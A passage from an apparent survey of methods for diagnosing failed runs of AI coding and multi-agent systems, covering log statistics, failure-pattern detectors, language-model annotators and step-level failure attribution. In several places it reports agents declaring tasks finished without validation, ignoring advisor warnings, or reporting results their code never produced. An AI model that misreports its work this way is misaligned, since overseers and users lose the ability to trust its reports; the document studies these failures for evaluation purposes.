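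The length of failed attempts also varies between agents. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that, in tests on scientific code, an agent using a Qwen model averaged 48.5 minutes per failed attempt, while one using Claude Haiku averaged 7.7. Testing each task only once can also mislead. In the same study, among agents with complete data, 28% of model-task pairs included both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. Some of Mehtiyev and Assunção's contested outcomes would probably have changed on a second try, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

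Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, then using a regression that controls for the task, model and benchmark. They advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, reports that longer runs failed more often, but the authors caution that this does not show that changing the limit on an agent's actions would help.

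### What agents do with their steps

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that how an agent uses its steps is more informative than how many it takes. They compare two runs in the SWE-agent scaffold on a Django bug with a one-line fix. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude looked through the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, causing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

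Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78), and agents that spent more of the run on validation solved more (0.50). Trae, running a Doubao model, was a clear exception to the validation pattern, solving 78% of the tasks with 0.1% of its steps spent on validation.

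These correlations are across agents, so each uses only 19 data points and again does not control for ability. Newer models may both read more before editing and write better code, without the reading causing the better code.

These features are also hard to use for diagnosing individual runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção took a closer look at six agents and found that each behaved nearly the same way on simple and complex tasks. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing immediately whatever the task. If an agent does this in all its runs, the habit cannot explain why some fail and others succeed. They suggest a monitor that flags premature editing in the first ten steps, but it might mostly flag weak agents.

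The grid of runs also helps show whether failures come from the model or the scaffold. Two agents that both used Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, compared with 71% for two that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of this increase is due to chance, because two agents that each solve almost 80% of tasks will often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, still rises from about 0.43 to 0.79 when calculated from the published success rates. Agents with the same scaffold but different models agreed on between 47% and 88% of tasks.

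Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold and that the scaffold's influence shrinks as models improve. In their data, changing the scaffold made a difference of 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Later results on the same 500 tasks don't fit this trend. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 78.4% of them in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 64.2% in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode was 6 points. The small gap for Opus 4.5 may reflect the two scaffolds compared more than a general pattern across scaffolds.

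### Rules that name a pattern

Averages describe groups of runs, but an engineer also needs to know which runs to open and where to look in them. TraceProbe tries to identify both. Shu and colleagues applied it to 2,500 runs, covering five combinations of scaffold and model on each of the 500 tasks.

TraceProbe sorts every step into one of nine action types: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigating, fetching or reasoning. It then uses rules to label each step's effect. An edit "survived" if it lasted to the end of the run and was "reverted" if a later edit overwrote it. A read or search is "justified" if it concerned a file that the reference solution changes, and "off-anchor" if it succeeded but concerned some other file. Further labels cover failed actions, reasoning, and successful steps such as updating a plan. The labels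 do not measure whether an action was right, so a wrong edit still counts as survived if it is never overwritten.

A set of detectors then searches each run for named patterns, using thresholds that Shu and colleagues fixed before the evaluation. The table lists five of the detectors, with the share of successful runs and the share of failed runs in which each pattern appeared.

| Detector | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
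|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or validation command | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-read churn | Reads the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Tool oscillation | At least two cycles of reading, writing and rereading one file, where the write fails or is later undone | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Unsupported completion claim | The final message claims success, but no validation has passed since the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |
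| No formal tail validation | No recognised validation command after the last edit and within the final five actions | 63.2% | 58.2% |

A search loop is the clearest warning sign of failure, but still a weak one. In the published counts, 34% of runs flagged for a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one.

Task difficulty accounts for part of even this 15-point gap between failed and successful runs. Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, 49.5% on medium ones and 67.6% on hard ones, with difficulty based on how long human annotators expected a fix to take. If loops had no connection with the outcome within each of these groups, they would still appear in about 50% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones. Difficulty therefore explains about 6 points of the gap, and a finer measure might explain more. Shu and colleagues treat most of their detectors as signs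 of a difficult task rather than predictors of failure for this reason.

They also ran the unchanged detectors on 266 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, but tool oscillation and unsupported completion claims were now more common in successful ones. Some patterns reflected the scaffold. Claude Code and OpenCode solved similar shares of tasks on this benchmark with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Code made at least five edits without first using a planning tool in 49.6% of its runs, compared with 0.4% for OpenCode.

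A rule can also miss some of what it is meant to count, and rerunning it on the same logs will repeat the error. About 38% of the 2,500 runs had a recognised validation command near the end, yet fewer than 5% of runs in any of the five settings were counted as reaching the first passing validation milestone. The agents solved between 64% and 78% of the tasks, so the rule probably fails to recognise many passing tests.

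### Lining up two runs

TraceProbe can also compare a failed run with a successful run on the same task. It looks for the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order in both runs, allowing for gaps. Suppose that in the successful run, the agent reads file A, edits A and runs the tests. In the failed run, it reads A, reads B, edits B, edits A and runs the tests. The matching series is "read A, edit A, run tests", so an engineer should look at the work on B.

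Comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task avoids the problem of task difficulty, but a difference between the two runs is not necessarily what caused the failure. Shu and colleagues compared runs of GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, OpenCode and Codex. In 95.0% of the pairs with one failed and one successful run, the two runs had worked on noticeably different files. The figure was 93.0% in a broader comparison not limited to failures, so these two scaffolds tend to explore different files in general. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 38.5% for the pairs with a failure and 18.6% overall, which makes the difference in files more informative.

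Majgaonkar and colleagues found that over 90% of successful patches on SWE-bench Verified changed every file that the reference solution changes, but only 28% to 32% changed all the same functions, so editing a different function from the reference is not necessarily a mistake. Between 59% and 67% of failed patches also changed the right files, so finding the file was usually not the problem.

TraceProbe also detects differences at the level of functions, and the first such difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed run ended. Shu and colleagues present it as a place to start reading. They state that the tool is not "a per-run root-cause oracle" and that it produces hypotheses about a failure without establishing the cause.

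### Failures that raise no error

The main objection to log statistics is that many failures contain no event that a rule could detect. In the website run from Terminal-Bench, the decisive mistake involved a `cd` command that printed nothing. Mehtiyev and Assunção's code would put this command in category G, the same as a harmless change of folder. The pages the agent then wrote in the wrong place would look like ordinary clean edits.

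In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how common silent failures are in three multi-agent systems. About 75% of the failures were answers that looked plausible but lacked necessary detail or contained a wrong fact. Another 16% were empty answers, which a simple rule could catch. Software exceptions made up 6.4% and timeouts 1.9%.

The 75% figure may not apply to coding agents, whose compilers and tests produce more error messages. The systems ran on small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a language model assigned the failure categories, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, a program that checked only for crashes and timeouts would have missed most of these failures.

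Logs can also reveal failures that are easy to miss in the text. In some of Ma's runs, one agent found the correct answer, but a planning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. A language model judging such a run from its text alone could call it a success because the correct answer was there, but the timing data showed that the system never finished.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's statistics were of limited help in explaining 12 of the 55 tasks that no agent solved. These tasks looked simple. Each reference solution changed at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had expected each task to take under an hour. To find out what made them hard, the researchers compared them with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent had solved, using 90 features of the task, its tests and its description.

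Five of the 90 features differed between solved and unsolved tasks at the 5% significance level. This is weak evidence, because about four or five would pass by chance if none of them mattered. The strongest was the number of failing tests a patch had to fix, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones. This difference was too large to attribute to chance, but three of the unsolved tasks had only one such test, and the difference was no longer significant among the smallest patches.

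The researchers read the runs and found that the best agent had located the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. They concluded that in ten of the 12 cases it had made its change in the wrong part of the program's design. One task involved the plotting library matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. When a user saved such a figure, the library stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time the figure was reopened. The agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display, whereas the reference solution changed three lines in the code that saves the figure.

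No symbol in their code could distinguish these two repairs. The agents' patches on these tasks ran without errors and passed the agents' own tests, so they resembled good work in every feature the string recorded. Reading also left some cases unclear. In one Django task, the agent apparently applied the fix proposed in the bug report, while the reference solution redesigned the code, so an overly narrow test may partly explain the failure.

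Still, a count narrowed the 500 tasks to these 12. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends using statistics this way, to select runs of different lengths and scores for reading, as well as runs from tasks where repeated attempts gave different results.

Kirgis and colleagues similarly searched τ-bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests under an airline's written policy. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to review the runs, and checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

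## Using language models to read and classify runs

Some researchers think language models remove the need to choose between reading runs by hand and computing statistics over them, because a model can read the text of every run and return findings that a program can count. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* argues for this approach on the grounds that run lengths and success rates explain little, human analysis takes a lot of work when runs have hundreds of steps, and classifiers built on fixed categories are too rigid for new tasks and behaviours.

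Researchers use language models to apply existing taxonomies to runs and to create new ones. They can check a model's labels against human labels for the same runs, but there is no list of correct answers for checking a new taxonomy.

### What an accuracy of 94% is worth

The best-known language-model annotator applies the MAST taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a run, definitions of the taxonomy's 14 failure modes, and some human-annotated examples. The model listed the failure modes it found and gave a reason for each. The researchers compared its labels with expert labels on held-out runs, then repeated the test without the examples.

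| What the model received | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of the model's labels that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model also gave.

Accuracy counts every yes-or-no judgement, and for most modes in most runs the answer is no. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement to expect by chance:

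chance agreement = (accuracy − κ) / (1 − κ)

The agreement expected by chance is (0.89 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.74, without examples, and (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), also about 0.74, with them. Two annotators would agree that often if each marked about 15% of the failure modes as present at random. An annotator who marked every mode as absent without reading anything would be right about 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

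An accuracy of 0.89 is therefore only about four points higher than what is possible without reading the runs. Precision and recall are more informative. The model missed 38% of the failures that experts saw when it had no examples, and 23% when it had examples.

The test was also small. Experts labelled 21 runs across all their agreement rounds, which gives at most 294 judgements, of which perhaps 45 were "present". Changing five labels could move recall by 11 points.

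### Checks on newer models

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to systems in which a cheap model carries out a task and may consult a stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled more than 1,600 failed runs with one primary failure mode each. In a sample of 40 runs, the human label matched Gemini's in 35 (87.5%).

Sowietzki and colleagues set this figure beside MAST's 94%, but the two are not comparable, because it is harder to agree on one of 14 modes than on 14 yes-or-no questions whose answers are mostly no. With only 40 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

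The same model gave the advice and assigned the labels, so it might have labeled advice as ignored when the cheap model never received it. The human check found that in every sampled run where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, the cheap model had received the warning, corrected nothing, and declared the task finished.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* compares two ways of using a model to judge runs in which agents carry out research projects. In the simpler one, Claude Opus 5 receives the transcript and labels it in a single call. In the other, an agent judges the run. It receives the code, logs, data files and final report as well as the transcript, and can run the code. It has to cover every stage of the research and support each problem it identifies with a line number, a file name, a code identifier or an exact value. A separate program rejects the judge's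 report if it is thin or cites too little, and the judge then rewrites it.

The researchers compared both with the experts' labels on 50 runs, which use 45 failure patterns grouped under four root causes.

| Annotator | Kappa, 45 patterns | Kappa, 4 root causes | Recall, 45 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call on the transcript | 0.53 | 0.62 | 63.5% |
| Agent with access to the files | 0.75 | 0.83 | 80.7% |

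The researchers credit access to the files. This is plausible, because an agent can report a result that its code never produced, and detecting this requires comparing the report with the code. However, the agent judge also had a stricter rubric and the chance to redo its work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the files. A language model helped decide whether the judge's findings matched the experts', so the figures are not based on human judgement alone. The judge may also perform worse than the overall kappa suggests on faults in an agent's thinking, where the experts agreed less.

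Letting the annotator see the files will probably matter more as agents take on work that leaves less evidence in text. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from professional practice. Agents work through screenshots and mouse clicks as well as commands, and they may have to deliver a spreadsheet, a design or a media file. An annotator that reads only the transcript could miss faults visible only on the screen or in the finished file. Pass marks help little in diagnosing failures on the hardest tasks, where the average full pass rate was below 1% with models such as GPT-5.5.

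Splitting the reading into stages can also help. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Models given a whole debate to label did so unreliably. They sometimes recognised broad categories but did poorly on labels that depended on whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

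Pitre and colleagues have a model write a card for each debate, listing the errors in each round with the supporting evidence. The model then proposes three to eight tags, and a further step matches the tags to the taxonomy or leaves them unmatched. They checked the resulting labels against human annotations of 200 failed debates. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for six broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones.

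Common labels inflate the procedure's score of 0.91, just as rare labels inflated MAST's accuracy. The procedure labeled 94.9% of failed debates as containing a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% as containing a faulty group decision. With labels this common, an annotator that read nothing and gave every debate the five most common categories would score about 0.77. The procedure does clearly better than that, but only by about 0.14.

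### How instructions change the labels

A model's labels depend on the assumptions in its instructions. Pitre's main procedure assumes that the debate failed. To see which errors also occur in successful debates, the researchers had the model review 500 of them using a different prompt, which hid the outcome and allowed it to report no errors. The model reported at least one error in 91.2% of these debates.

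Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in how often groups kept a wrong interpretation of the question after someone had challenged it, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Communication errors, however, were more common in successful debates, at 34.6% against 18.4%. Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to the prompts, because the model reported minor faults when the prompt hid the outcome but passed over them when the prompt revealed it. They therefore interpret only the large differences. Hindsight may explain part of even those, since a model told that a group chose the wrong answer has a reason to call its agreement premature.

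Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, found a related bias in models asked to predict whether a run had succeeded. Making the models check the run against a list of failure codes, one at a time, lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on passing runs and on failing runs) by 0.13 to 0.24 on a set of mathematics problems. The models found real faults in successful runs and concluded that the runs had failed. In a separate test on 85 command-line runs, from tasks that had both passing and failing runs, the median passing run received 3 failure codes and the median failing run received 4.

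Labels can also change without any important change in the instructions. Pitre and colleagues had a model mark premature consensus in 304 debates twice, in independent passes with nearly identical definitions. The two passes agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). This supports Shu and colleagues' decision to keep model labels out of their main results. It also suggests that researchers who use such labels should run the annotator more than once and report how often its labels differ between runs.

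### Letting models invent the categories

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* presents AutoTraceGT, a system that automates the method experts used by hand for MAST. It divides the work among several model roles.

For open coding, a model reads one run at a time, in chunks of 50 messages if the run is long, and carries a short memo from each chunk to the next. It splits the run into episodes and records a label of two to five words for each one, along with the step numbers, a quotation and a note on anything uncertain. The prompt requires each label to name a kind of behaviour, such as "persists without adjusting strategy", rather than an event, such as "retries failed action". It also bans terms such as "hallucination" and "context window", and instructs the model to replace any label it could have written before reading the run. These rules are meant to stop the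 model from finding only expected faults.

For axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of 30 runs into categories. It notes whether each category occurs in failed runs, successful runs or both, and how the categories are connected.

A codebook manager then compares the batch's categories with those from earlier batches. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split one or flag one for attention, and it logs a reason for each decision. It tends to merge categories. One category from software-engineering runs, "edit application errors", grew from 9 coded episodes to 84 by the tenth version, after absorbing ten proposed categories. Anyone can check these mergers in the log. An engineer might object to some of them because the category now combines two problems that need different repairs, edits that broke the syntax and edits to the wrong file.

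The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two consecutive batches. A final model call then picks a central category and writes an explanation of why runs fail. For one set of runs, the central category was "persistent repetition without adaptation".

This stopping rule is looser than the usual standard of saturation. The median share of additions at the end was 5.6% across 12 codebooks for software-engineering runs. One codebook took six batches, or at most 180 of the 2,000 available runs. The system therefore builds its categories from a sample, as people do, although a model can then apply them to every run.

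The manager's instructions favored merging, which could have hidden new categories and made the process stop too early. The researchers tested this by removing that preference and rerunning the later stages. The share of additions barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.9%, and still satisfied the stopping rule. But the codebook ended with 26 categories instead of 20, so its level of detail depends partly on the wording of the manager's instructions.

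### How much of a human taxonomy the models recover

The researchers tested the categories on three benchmarks for which experts had already defined failure types and written an explanation of each failed run. In ALFWorld, agents do household tasks in a simulated home. In GAIA, they answer varied questions that require research and tools, and in WebShop, they do shopping tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Human categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Precision | Runs matched |
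|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 100 | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 50 | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 50 | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

Recall is the share of human categories that AutoTraceGT's codebook covers, and precision is the share of its own categories that have a human counterpart. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one category covers the expert's explanation. (Some of the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the listed categories or runs, so differences of a few points mean little.)

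On GAIA, the codebook covered almost three-quarters of the human categories, but for about two runs in five, none of its 17 categories fit what the expert had written. The codebook either missed some of the more common failures or had categories too general to capture particular ones. GAIA's tasks are also more varied than shopping tasks, so 50 runs probably contain fewer patterns to find.

Low precision is less of a problem, because a category without a human counterpart may be one the experts overlooked. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 such categories, accepted every one as a real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In GAIA runs, for example, agents sometimes announced a change of plan and then carried on as before. The human list had no category for this because the experts sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, and this one falls between planning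 and acting.

GPT-5 decided which categories matched, and GPT-5-mini, a closely related model, had built the codebooks. The two students checked 100 of GPT-5's decisions on category pairs. Kappa was 0.74 between the two students, and 0.66 and 0.76 between each student and GPT-5. On the 87 pairs where the students agreed, they overturned seven of GPT-5's rejections and one of its acceptances, so the recall and precision figures are more likely to be slightly too low than too high. The students did not check whether a category explained a particular run, so the figures for matched runs, including GAIA's 58%, were not checked in this way.

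The repeated rounds seem to help. When GPT-5-mini built a codebook in a single pass, from as many runs as would fit into one prompt, the codebook covered 54.5% to 63.6% of the human categories. Part of the difference may be because the model read fewer runs in the single pass.

### Putting questions to a whole collection

Once a codebook is finished, a language model can mark each category as present or absent in every run. Researchers can then search for behaviours associated with failure. Kirgis and colleagues used a simpler version of this method in their review of airline tasks.

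AutoTraceGT fitted a regression that predicts failure from the categories and their combinations. In web-browsing runs, clicking a visible button or link was associated with success (coefficient −2.59), but clicking and then declaring the task complete without checking the result was associated with failure (+3.28). Counting clicks alone would have missed this difference. In software-engineering runs, broad workarounds were associated with failure (+4.10), while agents that looked around and then wrote a small script to reproduce the bug tended to succeed (−1.82).

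The regression does not control for the task, so broad workarounds may be associated with failure only because agents try them on hard bugs. The model that grouped the labels into categories also had each run's outcome, which could have biased it toward categories that separate failures from successes.

### A taxonomy for one system

AdaMAST, the method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies*, produces a separate taxonomy for each system that developers want to improve. Cemri and colleagues argue that a general list such as MAST cannot cover faults in roles or subjects its makers never saw. For example, an agent in a programming contest might commit to a greedy strategy, taking the best-looking option at each step, on a problem that needs a different method.

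The taxonomy has three fixed headings, one for each kind of repair. System-level faults call for changes to the scaffold, role-specific faults for changes to one agent's part in the system, and domain-specific faults for more knowledge of the subject. Models fill in everything under these headings in eight steps:

1. A model describes the subject matter and its common errors from a sample of runs.
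2. It works out what role each agent plays. An ordinary program then flags loops, refusals, cut-off answers and tool errors.
3. In steps 3 to 5, models propose failure codes under each of the three headings, with two passes per heading.
4. In steps 6 to 8, models remove duplicates, check that each code is under the right heading, and look for gaps.

Across 203 taxonomies, the median number of codes fell from 24 proposed to 20 in the final version.

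Unlike grounded theory, which starts without predefined categories, AdaMAST has a model suggest likely system-level and domain-specific faults before it examines individual runs. The model then keeps the faults for which it finds evidence. Only the role-specific codes come entirely from the runs. This method is efficient, but it brings back some of the risk of finding what one expects, which AutoTraceGT's open coding tries to avoid.

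The resulting taxonomies differ widely by domain. A system for graduate-level mathematics had essentially no separate roles and received 13 codes, including one for stopping a derivation midway and submitting an intermediate value. A system for programming contests received 25 codes, 13 of them tied to roles. Across all pairs of the six domains, an average of only 14% of the combined codes appeared in both taxonomies. The overlap was 47% for system-level codes alone, so a general taxonomy can still cover many faults in scaffolds.

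Before developers use a taxonomy, four language models apply it to five runs that were not used to build it. The models discuss their disagreements and share rules and worked examples as they go. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa, which measures agreement on broad areas of failure rather than on individual codes, reaches 0.75. If it falls short, the method merges, adds or redefines codes and repeats the test, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues state that the test shows that the codes are used consistently, not that they are correct.

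To test correctness, the researchers used TRAIL, a set of 117 GAIA runs that four software engineers had annotated with 20 categories of their own. The same panel of four models labelled these runs once with the engineers' categories and once with AdaMAST's, using the same prompts. The models' agreement with the engineers was 0.516 using the engineers' categories and 0.682 using AdaMAST's. Surprisingly, the models reproduced the experts' judgements better with a different vocabulary. One possible reason is that definitions written by a model are easier for models to apply. The comparison covers only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system faults), so it gives little evidence of whether the models picked the right category within an area.

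### Do models share the agents' blind spots?

A model may classify an agent's mistake as reasonable because it would have made the same one. In the website run, an annotator built on a similar model might also treat the lack of output after `cd` as success and identify the later git error as the cause of the failure. Comparing labels from several models would not reveal this mistake if they all made the same assumption.

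AutoTraceGT reports that codebooks built by different models from the same runs resemble each other more than codebooks built from different sets of runs, so the categories must depend on the runs and not only on the model. But the four models in this test were all GPT models. When the researchers repeated the software-engineering test with Gemini 3 Flash, the process settled on a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 in a codebook by GPT-5-mini. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot rule out biases common to all leading models, and recommends treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

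Using models from different companies should help if they miss different faults. Cemri and colleagues tested this on TRAIL by comparing a mixed panel (two GPT models, one Claude and one Gemini) with four copies of GPT-5.4. The table shows each panel's agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, for different numbers of members required to report a fault before it counted.

| Panel | One member is enough | At least two | At least three |
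|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| Mixed models, citing passages and discussing | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The mixed panel did better than the panel of copies only when a single report was enough to count a fault. Cemri and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that the agreement does not depend on habits shared within one model family, but note in an appendix that the result reverses at higher thresholds. This is probably because different models notice different faults, which drop out when several members have to agree. Mixing models therefore did not clearly help by itself. When members of the mixed panel also had to cite passages from the run and discuss their findings, the panel beat the copies at every threshold, but the published comparison does not include a panel of copies that did the same.

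People can check more directly for failures that a model's categories miss if they read the runs before seeing those categories. Pitre and colleagues asked annotators to describe in their own words what went wrong in 200 failed debates before showing them the taxonomy. The taxonomy covered nearly all the errors people noticed in these debates, with 93.4% fitting one of the detailed labels and 98.1% fitting one of the six broad categories. Models had proposed most of the detailed labels, but the researchers had chosen the broad categories and edited the labels by hand.

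## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Suppose a language model correctly labels a failed 60-step run "no or incomplete verification". The engineer fixing the agent still doesn't know which step needed checking, or what was wrong there. Some researchers therefore think that even accurate categories and failure rates aren't enough to debug a system, and that a diagnosis has to name the responsible step in each run. They call identifying that step "failure attribution".

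Zhang and colleagues, who defined the task in 2025, argue that evaluation should help improve agents. However many metrics a benchmark reports, someone still has to work out from the logs which component to change. A failure rate also combines runs that need different repairs, such as the 44 "incorrect verification" runs, whose faults had five kinds of origin.

Finding the step by hand is slow. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 runs in Zhang's dataset, or about 27 minutes per run. When an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Barke and colleagues report similar times of 20 to 24 minutes per run.

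### The Who&When dataset

The 184 runs make up Who&When, which most later researchers have used to test their methods. All are failed attempts at real-world questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each question. These "algorithm-generated" runs have at most ten steps. The other 58, the "hand-crafted" runs, come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. They have 5 to 130 steps.

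Each label names the decisive step, the agent that took it and a reason. The three expert annotators judged by reading the runs and did not rerun the agents to check whether correcting the step would lead to success. Each annotator first labelled a third of the runs and marked the doubtful cases, which made up 15% to 30% of the labels. All three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. Later researchers have disputed some of the labels.

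In TRAIL (Deshpande et al., 2025), annotators marked errors where they occurred in a structured log and classified them as failures of reasoning, planning or execution. These labels help an engineer who wants to fix everything that went wrong, but they don't identify which error determined the outcome.

### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, a model reads the whole run and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the run one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

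Errors compound in the last two procedures. Suppose the decisive step is the sixteenth, roughly the average position in the hand-crafted runs. A model that checks steps in order and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a 46% chance of reaching the decisive step without a false alarm. Binary search on a 32-step run takes five decisions, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all five right in 33% of runs.

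The table gives the 2025 results with GPT-4o. The "right answer" is the correct answer to the original question. Developers have this answer for a test set but usually not for a customer's request.

| Procedure | Right answer given | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Yes | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
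| All at once | No | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | Yes | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Step by step | No | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | Yes | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | No | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

The study's best-known figures are 53.5% agent accuracy, from the all-at-once procedure, and 14.2% step accuracy, from the step-by-step procedure. Each is an average over these four settings, and no single procedure achieved both. A combined procedure that named the agent from the whole run and then examined only that agent's steps reached 12.3% step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs, using almost nine times as many tokens as the all-at-once procedure.

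The reasoning models of the time didn't solve the problem. On the hand-crafted runs, the step-by-step procedure reached a step accuracy of 13.8% with OpenAI's o1 and 6.9% with DeepSeek R1. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy with GPT-4o was close to zero for all three procedures.

When their predictions were combined across runs, all three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the procedures work better for aggregate statistics than for diagnosing single runs, which is a problem for anyone who wants such diagnoses to replace failure rates.

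### Why the right agent is easier to find

A random guess finds the decisive step 10% of the time in a 10-step run and 2% of the time in a 50-step run. Guessing the agent is much easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps. Suppose a browsing agent took 20 of the 50 steps, including the decisive one. Someone who picked a step at random would name the right agent 40% of the time. Someone who knew that the browsing agent was responsible, but guessed among its steps, would have an agent accuracy of 100% and a step accuracy of 5%.

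High accuracy at naming the responsible agent is weak evidence that a method has found the error. In tests for *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-4o read whole hand-crafted runs and named the right agent in 59.8% of them, but the right step in only 6.9%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) omits agent accuracy, partly because a method can score well by always naming the most frequent agent.

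The baseline for a whole dataset is the average, across runs, of the chance of guessing the right step. Hand-crafted runs average 52 steps, which would give a baseline of about 2% if they were all that long, but the short runs among them raise it to 5.1%. For the algorithm-generated runs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* gives a baseline of 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues report 19.1% for the same runs, which is hard to reconcile with an average length of almost nine steps. They found that the all-at-once procedure located steps less accurately than chance, but its accuracy is about equal to the lower baseline.

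Always choosing the longest step is an even simpler and stronger baseline. It is right in 19.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 19.5% of hand-crafted ones. On the hand-crafted runs, it beats GPT-5 with either the all-at-once procedure (4.6%) or the step-by-step one (18.4%).

Some published accuracy figures also count near misses as correct. Bi and colleagues report up to 77.8% on the algorithm-generated runs, but this allows an error of three steps in runs of at most ten. If the labelled step is the fourth of ten, seven of the ten possible guesses count as correct. When only the exact step counted, the same method and model scored 31.7% if given the task's correct answer and 28.6% without it. A near miss can still help an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

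### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx, a tool by Barke and colleagues, gathers evidence about individual steps before a model decides where the run went wrong. It first converts the log to a common format. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that should hold if the agent is working properly. It bases some on the tools' specifications and the written policy, if there is one, and these apply to every run. It writes others for the particular run, using the task and the steps so far.

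In one shopping task, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's reply, and the count did not match the agent's.

Each constraint has a guard, which determines the steps the constraint applies to, and an assertion, which those steps must satisfy. A guard might select only the steps that call a certain tool. Ordinary code checks assertions about structured data, such as whether two values match, and a language model checks those that require interpretation. AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and the supporting evidence.

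Finally, a judge model receives the run, the log of violations and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about nine failure categories. It looks for the critical failure step, which is the earliest failure that the agent does not recover from. It chooses the first step whose violations are enough to explain the run's failure. It can disregard a violation if the rest of the run suggests that the constraint was mistaken.

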